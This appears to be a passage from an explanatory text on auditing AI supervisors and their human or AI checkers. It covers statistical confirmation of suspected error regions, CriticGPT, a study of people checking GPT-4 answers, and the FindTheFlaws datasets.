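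Some systems also save expert time by using AI judges to check failures. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) has a group of AI judges validate each apparent failure of a model, clusters the validated failures, and uses a bandit algorithm to choose which clusters to retrain on. However, failures in a blind spot that the judges share would never reach the clusters.

### Confirming a suspected region

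All these searches deliberately favor answers that are likely to be wrong, so the error rate among the checked answers overstates the true one. The developer needs a separate test to confirm a suspected region:

1. Describe the region in words, precisely enough that someone can tell whether an answer belongs to it without knowing whether the answer is right.
2. Draw new members at random from answers that played no part in the search, whether or not they look wrong. Johnson and colleagues found that plausible descriptions of errors often fail this test.
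3. Have the expert check them, and compare the error rate with the rate elsewhere.
4. Demand stronger evidence if the search suggested many regions.

Suppose a search suggests 20 regions, and the expert checks 30 new answers from each. The supervisor's overall error rate is 4%, so an ordinary region would have about one error in 30. The usual standard of evidence is a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. With 20 regions, a simple correction divides this by 20, which gives 0.25%. Three of the regions might give these results:

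| Suspected region | Errors among 30 new answers | Chance of at least this many at a 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that handle dates | 22 | far below 0.25% |
| Answers that cite a statute | 4 | 3.1% |
| Questions about geography | 1 | 71% |

Only the date programs pass. Without the correction, the statute answers would pass too, since four errors are enough to meet the 5% standard. But if all 20 regions were ordinary, there would be a 46% chance that at least one had four or more errors. The correction raises the requirement to six errors and lowers that chance to about 2%.

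Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compare their sampling methods using a slightly less strict correction, the Holm procedure. The strongest result must be significant at 5% divided by 20, the next strongest at 5% divided by 19, and so on until one fails. Here it would lead to the same conclusion.

The test may miss milder problems. A region where the supervisor is wrong on 20% of answers, five times the overall rate, would produce six or more errors only 57% of the time. The developer could improve the odds by testing fewer regions with more answers each, but must choose the regions before seeing the new results.

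Confirming one region takes 30 trusted checks, and confirming 20 takes 600. Ruling out every region in a large family takes far more, about 15,000 labels in the earlier example of an audit with 20 properties.

Describing a region also makes it much easier to check when it is rare. A random sample would need about 30,000 answers to include 30 from a region that makes up 0.1% of them. But once someone suspects a problem with programs that handle dates, a keyword search or a language model can find them, and the expert only has to check 30. If there are too few, the developer can write new requests, although these may differ from what real users ask.

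When membership in a slice is harder to recognize, an annotator can train a program to recognize it. Zhang and colleagues found that their program learned faster when the annotator labeled the texts whose membership it predicted with the least confidence than when the annotator labeled random or deliberately varied texts. The program needs some known members to start with, so it can map a region someone already suspects but can't identify one in the first place.

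### When the checker is wrong too

The calculations so far assume that the expert is always right. With 1,000 checks, an expert who is right on 95% of answers and makes random mistakes could still expose the 3% blind spot, as the equally accurate student in the earlier example could. But a blind spot in a region with only one or two checked answers would be indistinguishable from the expert's own mistakes.

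Mistakes that the expert shares with the supervisor do more damage, because they cause no disagreement.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found that human checkers miss many errors in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out problems in answers, mainly in code. To create training examples with known errors, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. CriticGPT then learned from human ratings of its critiques through RLHF.

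CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into Python code than paid reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human had already rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer together with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

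These percentages have different bases. The 24% is a share of only the answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% is a share of the answers in a separate repeat of the rating. If the critic had flagged a quarter of all answers, its confirmed problems would also be 6% of the total, but people would have reviewed only a quarter as many answers to find them. Even then, the critic would be a good way to choose which answers experts should review.

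CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Reviewers who worked with it found about as many real problems as it found alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones. But McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones.

### When people check an AI's answer

The 24% may also be unreliable because the reviewers read the critic's complaint before they judged the answer. An experiment published in March 2026 suggests that people find it hard to check an AI's claim independently.

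In that experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a last estimate. GPT-4 also gave half of them suggestions about what to look up.

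GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done as well by always accepting GPT-4's answer. Their confidence in its answer rose when they saw it and again after the research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value.

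Participants' written explanations suggest a reason. When they found nothing that contradicted GPT-4, many took this as evidence that it was right, even if they had not understood the question well enough to recognize a contradiction. The suggestions were not much help either. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

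The study had no group that researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, so it can't show how much of the problem came from seeing that answer first. The participants were also not experts in these fields, and Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple procedures they tested. Still, it seems wise to hide the supervisor's verdict from whoever checks it. If a critic is available, the expert could record a judgment before reading the critique and another afterward, so the developer can see how often the critique changed the expert's mind.

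### Testing the checkers

A developer can measure how good the checkers are by giving them answers whose errors are already known. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) provides five datasets for this purpose, each containing long solutions and expert notes on the errors in the faulty ones.

| Dataset | Contents | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mainly in mathematics and science | inserted by GPT-4, reviewed by the researchers |
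| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 advanced science questions | drafted by GPT-4, mostly revised by experts to be more deceptive |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems, about half with a faulty solution | bugs inserted by GPT-4, confirmed by tests |

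The notes make it possible to tell whether a checker found the real error or rejected a solution for the wrong reason. The performance of leading models as critics varied between datasets, and human experts still did better than the best model on some tasks.

Trusted labels were also hard to get when building the datasets. Two clinicians answered each medical question, with internet access and a median of 29 minutes per question. Neither chose the official answer on 97 of the 319 questions. The researchers had deliberately picked questions on which GPT-4 mostly disagreed with the official answers, which probably increased the share of faulty official answers. Differences between British and American medical practice may also explain some cases. The researchers marked all 97 as unreliable and left them out of their main results.

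Experts also disagreed about individual errors. In the arguments about surgery, at least one of two reviewers objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598 of them.

Expectations may also have influenced one clinician, who judged all 319 medical questions. After the first 149, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. This clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. This is only weak evidence that a checker's beliefs about a supervisor can affect how many errors an audit finds, because the other clinicians' agreement barely changed and the later questions may have been different.
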